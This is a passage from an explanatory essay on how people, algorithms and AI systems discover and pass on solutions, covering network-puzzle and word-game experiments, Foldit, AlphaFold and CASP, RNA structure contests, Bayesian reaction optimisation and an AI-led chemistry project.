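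The machines' strategy spread easily at first. In the second generation, 90% of players in the mixed populations chose a machine to learn from, and at least one person in every population learned the strategy. Nine of the 15 populations still had it in the last generation. Brinkmann and colleagues counted a population as keeping the strategy if its best human player averaged more than 2,000 points, so one successful player out of eight was enough.

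| Average score | Second generation | Last generation |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed populations | 1,887 | 1,815 |
| Human-only populations | 1,482 | 1,586 |

The gap between the mixed and human-only populations shrank from 405 points to 229, more because the human-only ones improved than because the mixed ones declined. The mixed populations' averages stayed below 2,000, so many of their members either never used the strategy or made mistakes with it. But after the lesson, about 40% of players in their later generations wrote that one should accept losses, compared with 3% before it. The next generation never saw these notes, so people had worked out the rule from watching moves, and some could apply it to new networks.

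A rough calculation shows how much a group helps to preserve a strategy. In the last pilot study, 9 of 20 people imitated the strategy without error. At that rate, a chain with one person per generation would keep it through four handovers only about 4% of the time (0.45^4). Suppose instead that one person in a group of eight knows the strategy. Each newcomer has a 5 in 8 chance of seeing that person among the five candidates. If every newcomer who sees that person chooses them, and 45% of those newcomers succeed, there is a 93% chance that at least one of eight newcomers learns the strategy. The mixed populations did somewhat worse. The strategy survived three handovers between people in 9 of 15 cases, which corresponds to about 84% per handover, perhaps because human demonstrators make mistakes that a program doesn't.

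### When a machine's discovery lasts

Brinkmann and colleagues also simulated the experiment, varying how hard the best strategy was to find and to copy. Simulated players tried something new on half of their practice tasks. The researchers made machines 1,000 times as likely as people to find the best strategy on each of these tries. They chose this factor to represent faster processing and did not measure it.

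These settings determine the chance that someone in the first generation finds the strategy:

| A person's chance per try | Eight people | Three machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.4% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 60% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.002% | 0.9% |

Machines make a lasting difference only when a strategy is moderately hard to find, because people find an easy one without help and even the machines usually miss a very hard one. People must also be able to copy the strategy fairly reliably, or it disappears after the machines leave. They also need to see that it works better than what they already do. In the simulation, the benefit almost vanished when players copied someone at random instead of the best scorer they could see.

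The researchers needed ten rounds of pilot studies to design a puzzle that met these conditions. In an early version, only 4 of 10 people could reproduce the strategy after reading it in plain words. In a simpler version, people learned the strategy easily, but some found it unaided, which the researchers counted as a failure. They then hid the links ahead so that people could no longer work backwards from the large rewards. Later they removed the roughly 9% of generated networks where avoiding losses gave better results than seeking them.

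The experiment is good evidence that people can keep a strategy they would almost never have found. It can't show how often real problems are like this, and the figure of one in 600 is largely a result of the design. Brinkmann and colleagues defend hiding the links by arguing that people facing real problems often can't reason backwards either. That is reasonable, but hiding them also removed the method people had used to solve the earlier version.

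### A fairer contest

The puzzle exploited a known human tendency to avoid early losses, which the machine did not have. Money was probably not the reason people avoided these losses during practice, since their bonuses depended on the solutions they recorded later and on how well their learners did. The participants were also novices who typically spent under 14 minutes on the whole study, while the machine had a fast simulator. If the machine had needed 50 seconds per game, as people did, 5,000 games would have taken it almost three days.

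One fairer test would pay people to practise for the 14 hours that 1,000 networks require. If the chance of discovery were 1 in 6,000 on every network, a person who played 1,000 would have a 15% chance of finding the strategy. But that estimate is based on a single discovery, so the true figure could be anywhere from under 1% to about 60%. Long practice might also make people more adventurous, or more attached to the safe strategy. If most of them eventually found the better strategy, the machine's advantage would be mainly speed, but if hardly any did, the aversion to losses would matter more than the shortage of practice.

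Another test would keep the five minutes but pool the results. At six networks each, 167 people could cover 1,000 networks and enter every move in a shared record. The record would be of little use if everyone avoided losses, so a coordinator would have to assign some people to accept losses on purpose. If this worked, it would suggest that people mainly lacked a way to divide up the search and combine what they found, which they could not get by each working faster.

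### An algorithm whose influence faded

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers had a less encouraging result. Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, had 177 people play in 1,600 chains of eight. Each chain worked on one network of six points, where every move had a reward of −100, −20, 20 or 140. Players could see the whole network. They watched the previous player's eight moves, then had 15 seconds to enter their own.

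In half of the chains, an algorithm took the second position. The researchers made it willing to accept large losses but tuned it to score about as well as people, because they wanted to test a different bias rather than superior skill. The algorithm also copied the previous player's solution whenever its own was worse.

On networks where avoiding large losses was a mistake, the person after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than the person in the same place in a human-only chain. The next person gained about 13 points, but this estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from no effect, and later players gained nothing. Among solutions with equal scores, people copied about 17% fewer moves from the algorithm than from other people, although nobody told them which solutions came from the algorithm. They also copied human solutions less when those solutions contained large losses.

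Players in the 2022 chains saw only one predecessor, so they couldn't look for a better one. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *AI-Driven Cultural Evolution* describes the plan to replace these chains with groups so that players could choose whom to copy, which was expected to keep the machine's solutions in use. The later results fit that expectation, but the later experiment also gave the machine a much larger advantage and people a longer lesson, so it can't show how much of the difference came from choice.

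Repeated contact with algorithms may also help. In a simulation accompanying the 2022 experiment, the benefit lasted when algorithms appeared throughout the chain instead of only once. Go professionals are closer to this situation because they can consult a program every day.

### Mixed groups in a word-guessing game

In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) kept AI players in the group throughout. Players tried to guess a hidden word, such as "compass", and received a score for how close each guess was in meaning. Each game had ten rounds of ten guesses, and each new round began with the best earlier guess as a hint.

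The researchers ran 50 ten-round games in each of four conditions. In one, a different person played each round, and in another, one person played every round. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played every round in the AI-only games. In the mixed games, people and Gemini each played about half the rounds, and nobody told the people that some guesses might come from an AI.

| Players | Average best score per game | 95% interval |
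|---|---|---|
| People and AI | 119.8 | 102.1–137.4 |
| One person throughout | 113.8 | 96.8–130.9 |
| A different person each round | 113.2 | 96.4–129.9 |
| AI only | 94.8 | 79.0–110.6 |

Mixed groups had the highest average, but the intervals overlap too much for these figures to establish an advantage over people. Averaging the best guess from each round gives better evidence. By that measure, Li and colleagues found that mixed groups did significantly better than each of the other three. But only 28 people played in the mixed games, so a few good guessers could have raised the result.

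AI-only groups made early progress and then got stuck among similar words. When the target was "compass", their guesses clustered around musical instruments. People guessed a wider range of words, and mixed groups kept most of that variety. Combining Gemini with OpenAI's GPT 5.1 helped little. The average best guess per round was 72.7 for the two models together, 69.4 for Gemini alone and 83.5 for people with Gemini.

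Li and colleagues think people and AI adapted to each other. Gemini scored higher in mixed groups than on its own, while the people's gain was not statistically significant. But Gemini may have received better hints from people without changing how it searched. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones might get stuck less often.

Mixed teams don't always do this well. In earlier research, they did worse on average than the better of the person and the AI working alone. But the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* describes a reanalysis that found this conclusion too pessimistic.

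The word game also measures something different from the two network experiments. The mixed groups searched well together, but they gained little knowledge they could keep after the game, because Gemini's weights stayed fixed and a good guess for "compass" doesn't help in finding "pencil".

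## Protein and RNA structure: players, laboratories and AlphaFold

The games and puzzles so far had fixed rules, so a program could score every attempt immediately. Predicted protein shapes are harder to score. A protein is a chain of amino acids, smaller molecules that come in 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* gives the example of myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle. Its chain folds around a pocket that holds an iron-containing molecule, and oxygen binds to the iron.

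Biologists can read a protein's sequence, the order of its amino acids, cheaply and in bulk. Measuring its shape can take months or years, because they usually have to purify the protein, crystallise it and work out the positions of its atoms from how the crystals scatter X-rays. Structure prediction tries to calculate the shape from the sequence.

A program can estimate the energy of any proposed protein shape, and most proteins settle near their lowest energy. But the estimates are rough, and a wrong shape can score better than the right one. Only a measurement reliably shows whether a prediction is correct, so checking a prediction takes much more work than making one.

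### Folding proteins by hand

David Baker, a biochemist at the University of Washington, leads a laboratory that develops Rosetta, a program that searches for low-energy protein shapes. Volunteers lent the project their home computers, and a screen saver showed them the protein folding as the program worked. In the interview *Protein designer David Baker*, he recalls that some volunteers wrote in to say they could do better themselves. This led to Foldit, an online game in which players pull and twist a protein to improve a score based on Rosetta's energy estimate.

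Foldit players practise separately and share part of what they learn, some of it as recipes, which are small programs that carry out a series of moves. *Building de novo cryo-electron microscopy structures collaboratively with citizen scientists* reports that the winning players on four proteins generally folded the chain by hand at first and ran recipes towards the end. A recipe works the same way for everyone who copies it, but the ability to spot which part of a chain looks wrong is tacit and much harder to share.

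In 2010 Seth Cooper, Baker and colleagues compared the players with Rosetta on ten proteins. Laboratories had measured the structures but not yet published them, so nobody could look up the answers. The players' best solutions were clearly better than Rosetta's on five proteins, about as good on three and worse on two. *Design of embodied interfaces for engaging spatial cognition* cites this work, which involved more than 57,000 players, as showing that humans fold proteins better than computers. Ten proteins and one program are too few to support that conclusion, especially as the players relied on Rosetta's score.

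Foldit players did particularly well when a protein needed a large rearrangement. Moving a misplaced strand can mean pulling a compact structure apart, which makes the score much worse before it gets better. A program that rarely accepts a worse score tends to get stuck at a local optimum. In the network puzzle of Brinkmann and colleagues, people almost never accepted early losses. Foldit players could see the whole protein, which may be why they were more willing to accept such losses.

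*Determining crystal structures through crowdsourcing and coursework* (2016) reports a contest on a different task. Competitors had to fit a protein's chain into an electron density map, a blurred three-dimensional picture calculated from X-ray measurements. The contest included 469 Foldit players, 61 undergraduates, two trained crystallographers and automatic model-building programs. After the organisers removed the parts of the chain with no fixed position, the structure from a team of Foldit players was the most accurate.

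Two crystallographers are too few to represent their profession, and comparing their best result with the best from hundreds of players favours the players. The contest still shows that players without formal training can do this work to a professional standard. Their help is useful because, according to the same paper, about 85% of published protein crystal structures contain detectable errors. *Reconstructing biological molecules with help from video gamers* describes a continuing series of puzzles in which Foldit players correct published structures.

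### A retracted result about players and algorithms

The value of comparing players with a program depends on how good the program is. In the game Quantum Moves, from Aarhus University in Denmark, players used a mouse to drag an atom held in a beam of light. They had to move it quickly without leaving it sloshing like water in a carried glass. Researchers then used the players' movements as starting points for a program that refined them.

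*Exploring the Quantum Speed Limit with Computer Games* (2015), which *Nature* published in 2016, reported that players succeeded where purely numerical optimisation failed. In 2018 the physicist Dries Sels reported that a simple algorithm did better than the players. The computer scientist Allan Grønlund also got results that disagreed with the paper, and in December 2019 he traced the disagreement to a mistake the original team had made in programming its own algorithm.

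ScienceAtHome's *A mistake in numerical codes causes retraction of our Nature paper*, written by one of the paper's authors, explains that the researchers had compared the players with "a severely handicapped algorithm". After they corrected the mistake, the algorithm alone did about as well as the players and program together. *Nature* retracted the paper on 22 July 2020 at the authors' request. Science News' *Gamers outperform computer at quantum task* now opens with a passage from the retraction notice, which cites an error in the computer code and states that "the quantitative results reported are not valid".

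The players' solutions were still good, but there was no longer any evidence that they had found something an algorithm couldn't. In both Quantum Moves and the 2010 Foldit comparison, the researchers who had created the game also ran the rival program and had some interest in the game doing well. The Foldit result is more trustworthy because Rosetta was an established program and both sets of predictions were compared with independently measured structures. It still shows only how players compared with Rosetta as it was in 2010.

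### How AlphaFold 2 predicts a shape

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, presented in 2020, is far more accurate than the programs that Foldit players competed against. It first searches databases for sequences related to the protein being predicted, mostly versions of it from other species. It lines these up in a multiple sequence alignment, so that corresponding amino acids share a column. It can also use the measured structures of similar proteins as templates.

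The alignment contains indirect evidence about the distances between amino acids. Suppose the 12th and 60th amino acids touch in the folded protein. If a mutation makes one of them larger, the protein may no longer fold properly unless the other becomes smaller. Across thousands of species, the two columns of the alignment therefore tend to change together, even though the positions are far apart in the chain. *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* describes this use of amino acids that evolve together. In effect, the program learns from evolution's trial and error, since the surviving sequences are mostly ones that folded well enough to work.

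A chain of 300 amino acids has about 45,000 pairs. The first part of AlphaFold's network, the Evoformer, keeps an estimate for every pair and repeatedly uses the estimates to update the alignment and the alignment to update the estimates. It also makes the estimates consistent with one another, since if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C. A second part, the structure module, places the amino acids in space. The program then feeds the result back in as a new input and repeats the process three times, as *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* explains.

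During training, DeepMind compared the predicted positions with measured ones. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, measured the error from the position and orientation of each amino acid in turn. In outline, the quantity that training reduces is

the average over all *i* and *j* of min(10 Å, |*x*(*i*, *j*) − *y*(*i*, *j*)|)

Here *x*(*i*, *j*) is the predicted position of atom *j* relative to amino acid *i*, and *y*(*i*, *j*) is the measured one. An ångström (Å) is a ten-billionth of a metre. The 10 Å limit, applied to most training examples, prevents a badly misplaced region from dominating the average.

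### The CASP14 result

The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, or CASP, has tested prediction methods every two years since 1994. Its organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories are about to determine, but publish only their sequences. Research groups submit predictions, which independent assessors later compare with the measured structures.

One of CASP's main scores is

GDT_TS = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) / 4

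where *P*₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 Å of their measured positions when the two structures are laid over each other as well as possible, and likewise for 2, 4 and 8 Å. If 70% are within 1 Å, 90% within 2 Å and all within 4 Å, the score is 90.

At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4. According to Jumper and colleagues, its median error in the position of the chain was 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best method's was 2.8 Å. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* gives the totals in the official ranking as 244.0 for AlphaFold 2 and 92.1 for Baker's group, which came second. Each total is the sum of how far the group scored above the average on each protein, so the ratio between them doesn't mean that AlphaFold was 2.6 times as accurate.

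DeepMind then predicted structures in bulk. Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues reported in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (2021) that decades of experiments had covered 17% of the amino acids in human proteins. AlphaFold made confident predictions for 58%, including very confident ones for 36%. By 2022 its public database held over 200 million predicted structures, about a thousand times as many as laboratories had measured. In 2026 DeepMind and its partners added almost two million confident predictions of protein complexes, in which several chains fit together, according to The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale*.

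### Half a century of pooled measurements

DeepMind trained AlphaFold on existing measurements from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where laboratories have deposited their structures since 1971. Jumper and colleagues reported that laboratories had measured the structures of around 100,000 different proteins. *Starting at Go* (Rothman, 2023) describes AlphaFold as built on decades of this work and on statistical methods that other researchers had gradually developed.

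Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which generated its own attempts, AlphaFold learned from attempts that thousands of laboratories had already made and paid for. Because it learned from so many earlier measurements, it can predict a new structure before anyone measures that structure. In the invented example, AlphaFold resembles a system that starts with all 100,000 lessons the people shared.

Unlike people in most trades, the laboratories had also recorded their results in a common format, with enough detail for others to use, and put them in one place. Journals helped by requiring authors to deposit their structures. Developers elsewhere could therefore train a program on a laboratory's results decades later.

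DeepMind added some training examples without new measurements. An earlier version of the network predicted structures for about 350,000 sequences, and the final version trained on the more confident parts of those predictions as well as on measured structures. This is a little like self-play, except that there are no rules for checking whether an answer is right, so confident mistakes can enter the training data uncorrected.

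Every group at CASP could use the same archive, so pooled data alone can't explain AlphaFold's success. *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* describes slow improvement from the mid-1990s until 2016, with difficult proteins still out of reach, then large gains in 2018 and 2020 as deep learning arrived. CASP helped the groups share methods during the slow years. DeepMind pulled ahead because of its network design and computing power, but it needed a large archive to train on.

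The arrangement also depends on people continuing to share. When DeepMind released AlphaFold 3 in 2024, it initially kept the weights confidential, partly because a sister company wanted to use the program to develop drugs. OpenFold, a project that academic researchers started in 2021 to reproduce AlphaFold's advances, publishes its models, training data and code. Drug companies support it because they don't want to depend on Google, according to Understanding AI.

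### Eterna and the shortage of RNA structures

RNA is a chain of smaller molecules called nucleotides, which come in four kinds, labelled A, C, G and U. Cells use it to carry genetic instructions and for many other tasks. Like a protein, it folds, and its shape affects what it does. But laboratories have measured far fewer structures of RNA than of proteins, and structures of RNA alone make up only about 1% of the Protein Data Bank.

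RNA folds largely by forming pairs, with A joining U and G joining C. The list of pairs, called the secondary structure, determines much but not all of the final shape. In the online game Eterna, players work on the reverse of the prediction problem. *Power to the people* (Rowles, 2013) describes a typical round, in which players receive a target shape and a chain made only of A, then change the nucleotides until they expect the chain to fold into that shape.

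Eterna's organisers then make some of the designs in a laboratory and measure how well they fold, so players learn where the game's own calculation was wrong. Foldit's energy score can't provide this correction. The laboratory results come slowly and in batches, but Jeehyung Lee, Rhiju Das and colleagues reported in 2014 that the players' designs had become better than those of existing programs. The researchers also turned rules suggested by players into a new program, which beat the older ones.

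*Ribonanza* describes a much larger project that combined Eterna players with contestants on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. The players contributed designs to a library of 2,150,401 RNA sequences. Researchers treated RNA from the library with two chemicals that react mainly with unpaired or flexible nucleotides, so the pattern of reactions suggests which nucleotides are paired. Kaggle contestants then trained models to predict these patterns from the sequence. The researchers used what they learned from the contest to build a model called RibonanzaNet.

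Here, people learning separately supplied varied attempts, and a central model learned from all of them. The project could run so many chemical tests because they cost far less per molecule than determining full structures. The tests also provide much less information, as they show which nucleotides are probably paired but not where the atoms are.

Another way around the shortage is to calculate the training data. *中国科研团队发布开源核糖核酸序列基础模型* (Zhou, 2026) describes structRFM, a Chinese model trained on about 21 million RNA sequences with computed secondary structures. The developers found that it improved predictions of base pairs and, when added to another program, of three-dimensional shapes. This is evidence that calculated data can help, although the model may also learn the mistakes of the programs that produced the data.

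### Experts and programs at CASP16

CASP added RNA in its 2022 round, CASP15, where human experts did better than deep learning programs. The experts used software too, but guided it with published findings and their own judgement. In the next round, in 2024, 65 groups from 46 laboratories made predictions for 42 targets containing RNA or DNA (Kretsch, Hummer and colleagues, 2025, *Assessment of nucleic acid structure prediction in CASP16*).

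Vfold, GuangzhouRNA-human and KiharaLab, all groups of experts, took the top three places in the official totals in CASP's *RNA Predictions Analysis*. Vfold had 26.4 points, and the best automatic program, Yang-Server, came fourth with 17.6. Many groups, including Yang-Server, also did better than AlphaFold 3, which can predict both RNA and protein structures.

None of the groups did well by the standards of protein prediction. Kretsch and colleagues used the TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1, and counted predictions scoring above 0.45 as having roughly the right overall shape. No group scored above 0.8 on a natural RNA of a previously unseen kind. Success depended mostly on whether anyone had already measured a similar structure. The assessors divided 36 single-chain targets into those that groups generally predicted well and those that they all predicted poorly.

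| | Similar structure available | None available |
|---|---|---|
| Groups generally did well | 17 | 1 |
| All groups did poorly | 2 | 16 |

The only RNA predicted successfully without a similar known structure was OLE RNA, which has many known relatives in other species. Groups could apparently infer its shape by aligning their sequences, as AlphaFold does with proteins. After accounting for the available structures, Kretsch and colleagues found no notable improvement in accuracy over earlier blind tests. Secondary structure predictions were much better, and automatic methods also did well at them.

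The experts' advantage came partly from better use of scattered information. Vfold did especially well on targets with few related sequences in the alignments, where AlphaFold 3 ranked 19th, compared with 8th on targets with many. For some of the targets with few, researchers had published larger alignments or experiments on how the RNA works that the automatic search had missed. If experts win because they find papers that a program misses, better searching could remove much of their lead.

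In RNA-Puzzles, a separate series of blind tests, programs have 48 hours to make a prediction, while human experts have three to four weeks, according to a talk by Miao (2026). A program that is slightly less accurate than the experts may therefore be more useful to a laboratory with thousands of sequences.

### A contest for programs alone

In February 2025 a group including Das, who also runs Eterna, started a Kaggle contest to predict the three-dimensional structure of RNA. More than 1,700 teams submitted programs, which Kaggle ran on hidden targets without human help. In *Template-based RNA structure prediction advanced through a blind code competition*, Lee, He and colleagues (2025) compared the results with Vfold's predictions, using a version of the TM-score that doesn't require the nucleotides to match by number.

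| | Leaderboard during the contest | Ten later RNA-Puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Vfold experts | 0.461 | 0.507 |
| john | 0.671 | 0.491 |
| odat | 0.653 | 0.418 |
| Eigen | 0.615 | 0.425 |

The leaderboard scores overstate how well the programs did against Vfold. The teams could see their average score after each submission and adjust their methods. They also made many of their predictions nearly a year after Vfold, when more related structures were available. On ten later RNAs, which neither side had seen, Vfold had the highest average score. Its lead over john was small, and most of the differences between Vfold and the three best programs were not statistically significant. Ten targets are too few to show that the programs had caught up with Vfold, but the programs were much closer to it than at CASP16.

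The two leading teams used an older method, in which their programs searched the archive for similar structures to use as templates. Many newer deep learning programs leave this step out. The team called john used templates for some targets and a deep learning program for others, and would have scored higher on the final 20 targets with templates alone (0.593 instead of 0.577).

A large RNA of a kind known as GOLLD shows why searching for known structures matters. While Vfold's human experts were preparing their prediction, two publications and public entries in the Protein Data Bank already described similar structures from other laboratories. The experts failed to use them and got the shape wrong, scoring 0.373. Several Kaggle programs found the template automatically and scored above 0.8.

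Lee and colleagues later combined ideas from several teams in one model, RNAPro, which averaged 0.640 on the final targets. They built it after the answers were available, so that score isn't a blind result. When they removed parts of the model's input one at a time, its performance fell most without the templates.

### CASP17

CASP17 ran during 2026, and by June it had registered 195 expert groups and 74 automatic programs and released 35 RNA targets. CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques* (2026) reports that deep learning methods for RNA and DNA were usually no better than older methods at CASP16 and in the Kaggle contest, and that both failed badly when no similar structure had been measured. It also notes that new methods are appearing quickly.

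One of these is RNAbpFlow, from Virginia Tech, which works from an RNA's sequence and base pairs and doesn't need related sequences. Zhang (2026), in *AI模型以更少数据精准预测RNA三维结构*, reports that it predicted 12 of 14 RNA structures correctly in a blind benchmark, compared with 8 for AlphaFold 3. With so few targets, a difference of four is only moderate evidence that RNAbpFlow is better, and Zhang adds that programs using related sequences still do better on larger, more complex RNAs. RNAbpFlow's developers planned to enter CASP17.

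The organisers presented the results at a conference in Rome at the end of November. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, report for the Xinhua news agency that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories. The team's system runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects among their structures. The system ranked first among automatic programs on complexes of protein with RNA or DNA. But Mao and Yang give no results for predicting the structure of RNA alone, and a ranking of programs doesn't show how they compared with experts. CASP16 and the Kaggle contest remain the best published evidence for that comparison.

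### Where measurements still correct predictions

Predicting the structure of a single compact section of a protein is now a nearly solved problem. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues found in *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* that at least one group predicted the correct overall fold for every such section at CASP16. Errors remained in irregular regions, in shortened sequences and where a protein changes shape when it interacts with another. CASP's organisers also describe complexes of antibodies with their targets as a major area of failure. These complexes matter for drug development, but they are hard to predict because an antibody's binding site evolves too quickly to leave the long record of related sequences that AlphaFold relies on.

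At CASP16, no group correctly predicted the structure of a small piece of DNA that binds dopamine. Earlier publications had proposed a set of base pairs for it, but the measured structure contained only two ordinary pairs and didn't match the proposal. Experts and programs had presumably learned from the same publications, so having many predictors didn't help, and finding the correct structure required measuring the molecule.

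Programs can also fail to pick their best answer. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested AI agents that write and run code to predict protein structures. The agents did reasonably well when they could search databases of sequences and structures, but much worse without that access. When an agent had made several attempts, its choice among them was barely better than chance.

Prediction and measurement can help each other, though. X-ray measurements leave out some of the information needed to reconstruct a structure, and a good enough prediction can supply it. *RNA target highlights in CASP15* reports that experimenters used a predicted RNA structure this way to interpret their own data. The finished structure can then go into the public archive and serve as a template for related molecules. A laboratory that wants to improve RNA prediction would therefore help more by measuring a kind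 of RNA with no known relatives than by measuring another example of a familiar one.

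## Chemistry: human experimenters, optimisation programs and robotic laboratories

Chemists usually have to run a reaction to find out how well it works, and each run takes materials, equipment and time. Optimisation programs are designed to choose more useful reactions to run, and robotic laboratories let chemists run more of them. Chemists also lack an archive of past attempts as complete as the one AlphaFold learned from, because they seldom publish failed reactions.

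Chemists usually measure a reaction's success by its yield, the amount of product obtained as a percentage of the most that the starting materials could produce. The yield depends on the temperature, the solvent, the catalyst and many other conditions. Abigail Doyle, a chemist then at Princeton, points out in Princeton University's *Chemistry and computer science join forces to apply artificial intelligence* (2021) that there are far too many combinations for chemists to test them all.

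### Choosing the next reaction

Bayesian optimisation is a method for choosing experiments one after another. It makes use of the similarity between reaction conditions. A good yield at 100°C, for example, is some evidence about the yield at 110°C, whereas a doctor who tried one treatment in the bandit problem learned nothing about the others.

The program fits a statistical model to the yields measured so far. For each untested set of conditions, the model gives a predicted yield, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, which is larger where the prediction is less certain. The program combines the two numbers into a score, and the laboratory runs the reaction under the conditions with the highest score. The program then adds the result to its data and repeats the process.

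One common score is the expected improvement. This is the average amount by which the new yield would beat the best yield so far, *b*, counting any result that falls short as zero. If the possible yields follow a bell curve, it equals

(μ − *b*) Φ(*z*) + σ φ(*z*), where *z* = (μ − *b*)/σ

Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*, and φ(*z*) is the curve's height at *z*. In this invented example, the best yield so far is 70%.

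| Conditions | Predicted yield | Standard deviation | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71% | 2 points | 1.4 points |
| B | 65% | 12 points | 2.7 points |
| C | 50% | 15 points | 0.6 points |

A chemist who always ran the reaction with the highest predicted yield would choose A. The program chooses B, which will probably yield less than A but could yield much more. C's yield is even less certain, but its predicted yield is too low for the extra uncertainty to compensate.

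Suppose B gives 78%, 13 points more than predicted. If B and C use the same solvent and the model has learned that their yields tend to rise and fall together (correlation 0.8), the prediction for C rises by 13 points to 63%, and its standard deviation shrinks from 15 to 9. C is now the best choice, because A has almost no chance of beating 78%. But C's expected improvement is only about 0.2 points, so the chemist might reasonably stop. If B had given 45% instead, the prediction for C would have fallen to 30% and the program would have chosen A.

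Chemists often run several reactions at once. To choose a batch, the program can pick the first reaction, treat its predicted result as real, update the model and then pick the second. This keeps it from filling the batch with near-copies of one promising reaction.

### Fifty chemists and an optimiser

*Bayesian reaction optimization as a tool for chemical synthesis* (Shields, Stevens and colleagues, 2021) compared such a program with expert chemists and engineers. The test was a palladium-catalysed reaction that joins two ring-shaped molecules. The researchers chose 12 ligands (molecules that attach to the metal and change how it behaves), 4 bases, 4 solvents, 3 temperatures and 3 concentrations, giving 1,728 combinations. They measured the yield of each combination in the laboratory and built an online game from the results. Players chose five reactions at a time and immediately saw the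 measured yields.

Fifty chemists played, and the researchers ran the program 50 times, each time from a different random first batch. In the first batch of five reactions, the chemists' best yield was on average about 15% higher than the program's. By the end of the third batch, the program's average was ahead. Every run of the program eventually found a yield above 99%, but some of the chemists never did.

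Shields and colleagues also found the program more consistent, because its results depended less on which reactions it started with. Since the chemists' first choices were better than random ones, a laboratory might do best to let a chemist choose the first batch and the program the later ones, though the contest did not test that combination.

The result is good evidence that the program was more sample-efficient than an individual chemist on this reaction. But each player worked alone, so the contest can't show how the program would compare with a group of chemists who shared their data. If all 50 players had pooled their first batches, they would have had up to 250 results, about a seventh of all the combinations, before anyone chose a second batch. Players may also have tried less hard in an online game than they would with their own reactions.

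People had also chosen the reaction and the 1,728 combinations before the game began. The program could search only within those combinations, so it could not have found the best ligand if people had left it out.

### Finding crystals and finding where crystals form

A 2017 contest had a more mixed result. Lee Cronin's group at the University of Glasgow worked with a polyoxometalate, a very large molecule in which oxygen atoms link many metal atoms. According to Design World's *Man versus synthesis machine*, new polyoxometalates are hard to find because chemists have difficulty predicting how they assemble. The molecule must form in solution and then crystallise so that chemists can determine its structure.

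Human experimenters and a program each chose conditions to test. The program used a model that predicted whether a mixture would produce crystals. It chose experiments by active learning, which follows the same cycle as Bayesian optimisation but picks experiments that should improve the model's predictions instead of those likely to give the best result.

People obtained more crystals than the program. Chemistry World reports that the program explored about six times as much of the range of possible conditions, and that its predictions became about five percentage points more accurate than the people's. ChemistryViews' *A Variety of Polyoxometalates* reports that 100 random experiments did not improve predictions, so testing unusual conditions was not enough by itself.

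Which side did better depends on what the laboratory needs. Staying close to conditions that have already worked, as the people mostly did, suits someone who wants crystals quickly. A record of which conditions produce crystals and which don't is more useful to later chemists, and the program produced a better one. Its failed experiments helped locate the boundary between those conditions. But the researchers had designed the program to improve prediction, so judging the two sides by accuracy favoured it.

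Cronin thinks trained chemists tend to search in small steps from what they know. He also mentions a more practical reason for the difference, that handling many liquids is less of a burden for a robot than for a person. The people may therefore have avoided some experiments because the work was tedious.

In a follow-up on the same molecule, Duros (2019) paired people with robots. These teams predicted with 75.6% accuracy, compared with 71.8% for the algorithm alone and 66.3% for people alone. The teams' lead over the algorithm is only about twice its stated uncertainty, so it is moderate evidence that people still contributed something the algorithm lacked.

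### A new reaction in 31 days

In both contests, people decided what to investigate. In October 2026 Google DeepMind and Molecule.one, a Polish company, let an AI system make more of that decision. They combined Google's Gemini 4 Argon model with Maria, Molecule.one's chemistry program, which plans experiments for the company's robotic laboratory.

The dates come from IT之家's *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现*, a Chinese account of a TechCrunch report. The project began on 2 October, and within three days the system had proposed a topic and a detailed plan. The plan was to remove a single nitrogen atom from a molecule so that the parts on either side would join through a carbon–carbon bond. Many drugs contain structures of this kind, and making them usually takes several steps.

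On 12 October Maria planned 384 experiments in 30 minutes, and chemists then adjusted the plan. The robots started two days later, and Maria's analysis was ready six days after that. The reactions produced some promising intermediate products, but almost none had lost the nitrogen atom as intended. Human chemists examined the products and found that two starting materials used in nearly all the experiments reacted badly with each other. Neither the chemists nor the AI had foreseen this, as UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* also reports.

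One of the 384 experiments did not use the incompatible pair, and it worked. After some checks by hand, the chemists asked the system to replace the problem material and vary the other conditions. In the second round, 37 of 96 attempts succeeded. In a final test, six of seven reactions gave the intended product with every step in one vessel (a one-pot reaction).

The project produced 52 compounds, 39 of which had no exact match in two large commercial catalogues, and one of its reagents costs less than a tenth as much as a specialised alternative (Inc. Russia). A missing catalogue entry is weak evidence of novelty and doesn't show whether a compound is useful as a drug. The reaction worked with many different starting materials, which is better evidence of a useful discovery. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* lists the full account as a preprint, and Inc. Russia notes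 that the method still has to prove itself in industry.

Because the researchers tested 384 reactions in one batch, they could not use early results to change the rest. Nearly all the reactions shared the same fault, so most provided much the same information. A trial of a dozen reactions might have revealed the problem sooner. However, the large batch was varied enough to include the reaction that worked.

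### An additive and a cheaper protein mixture

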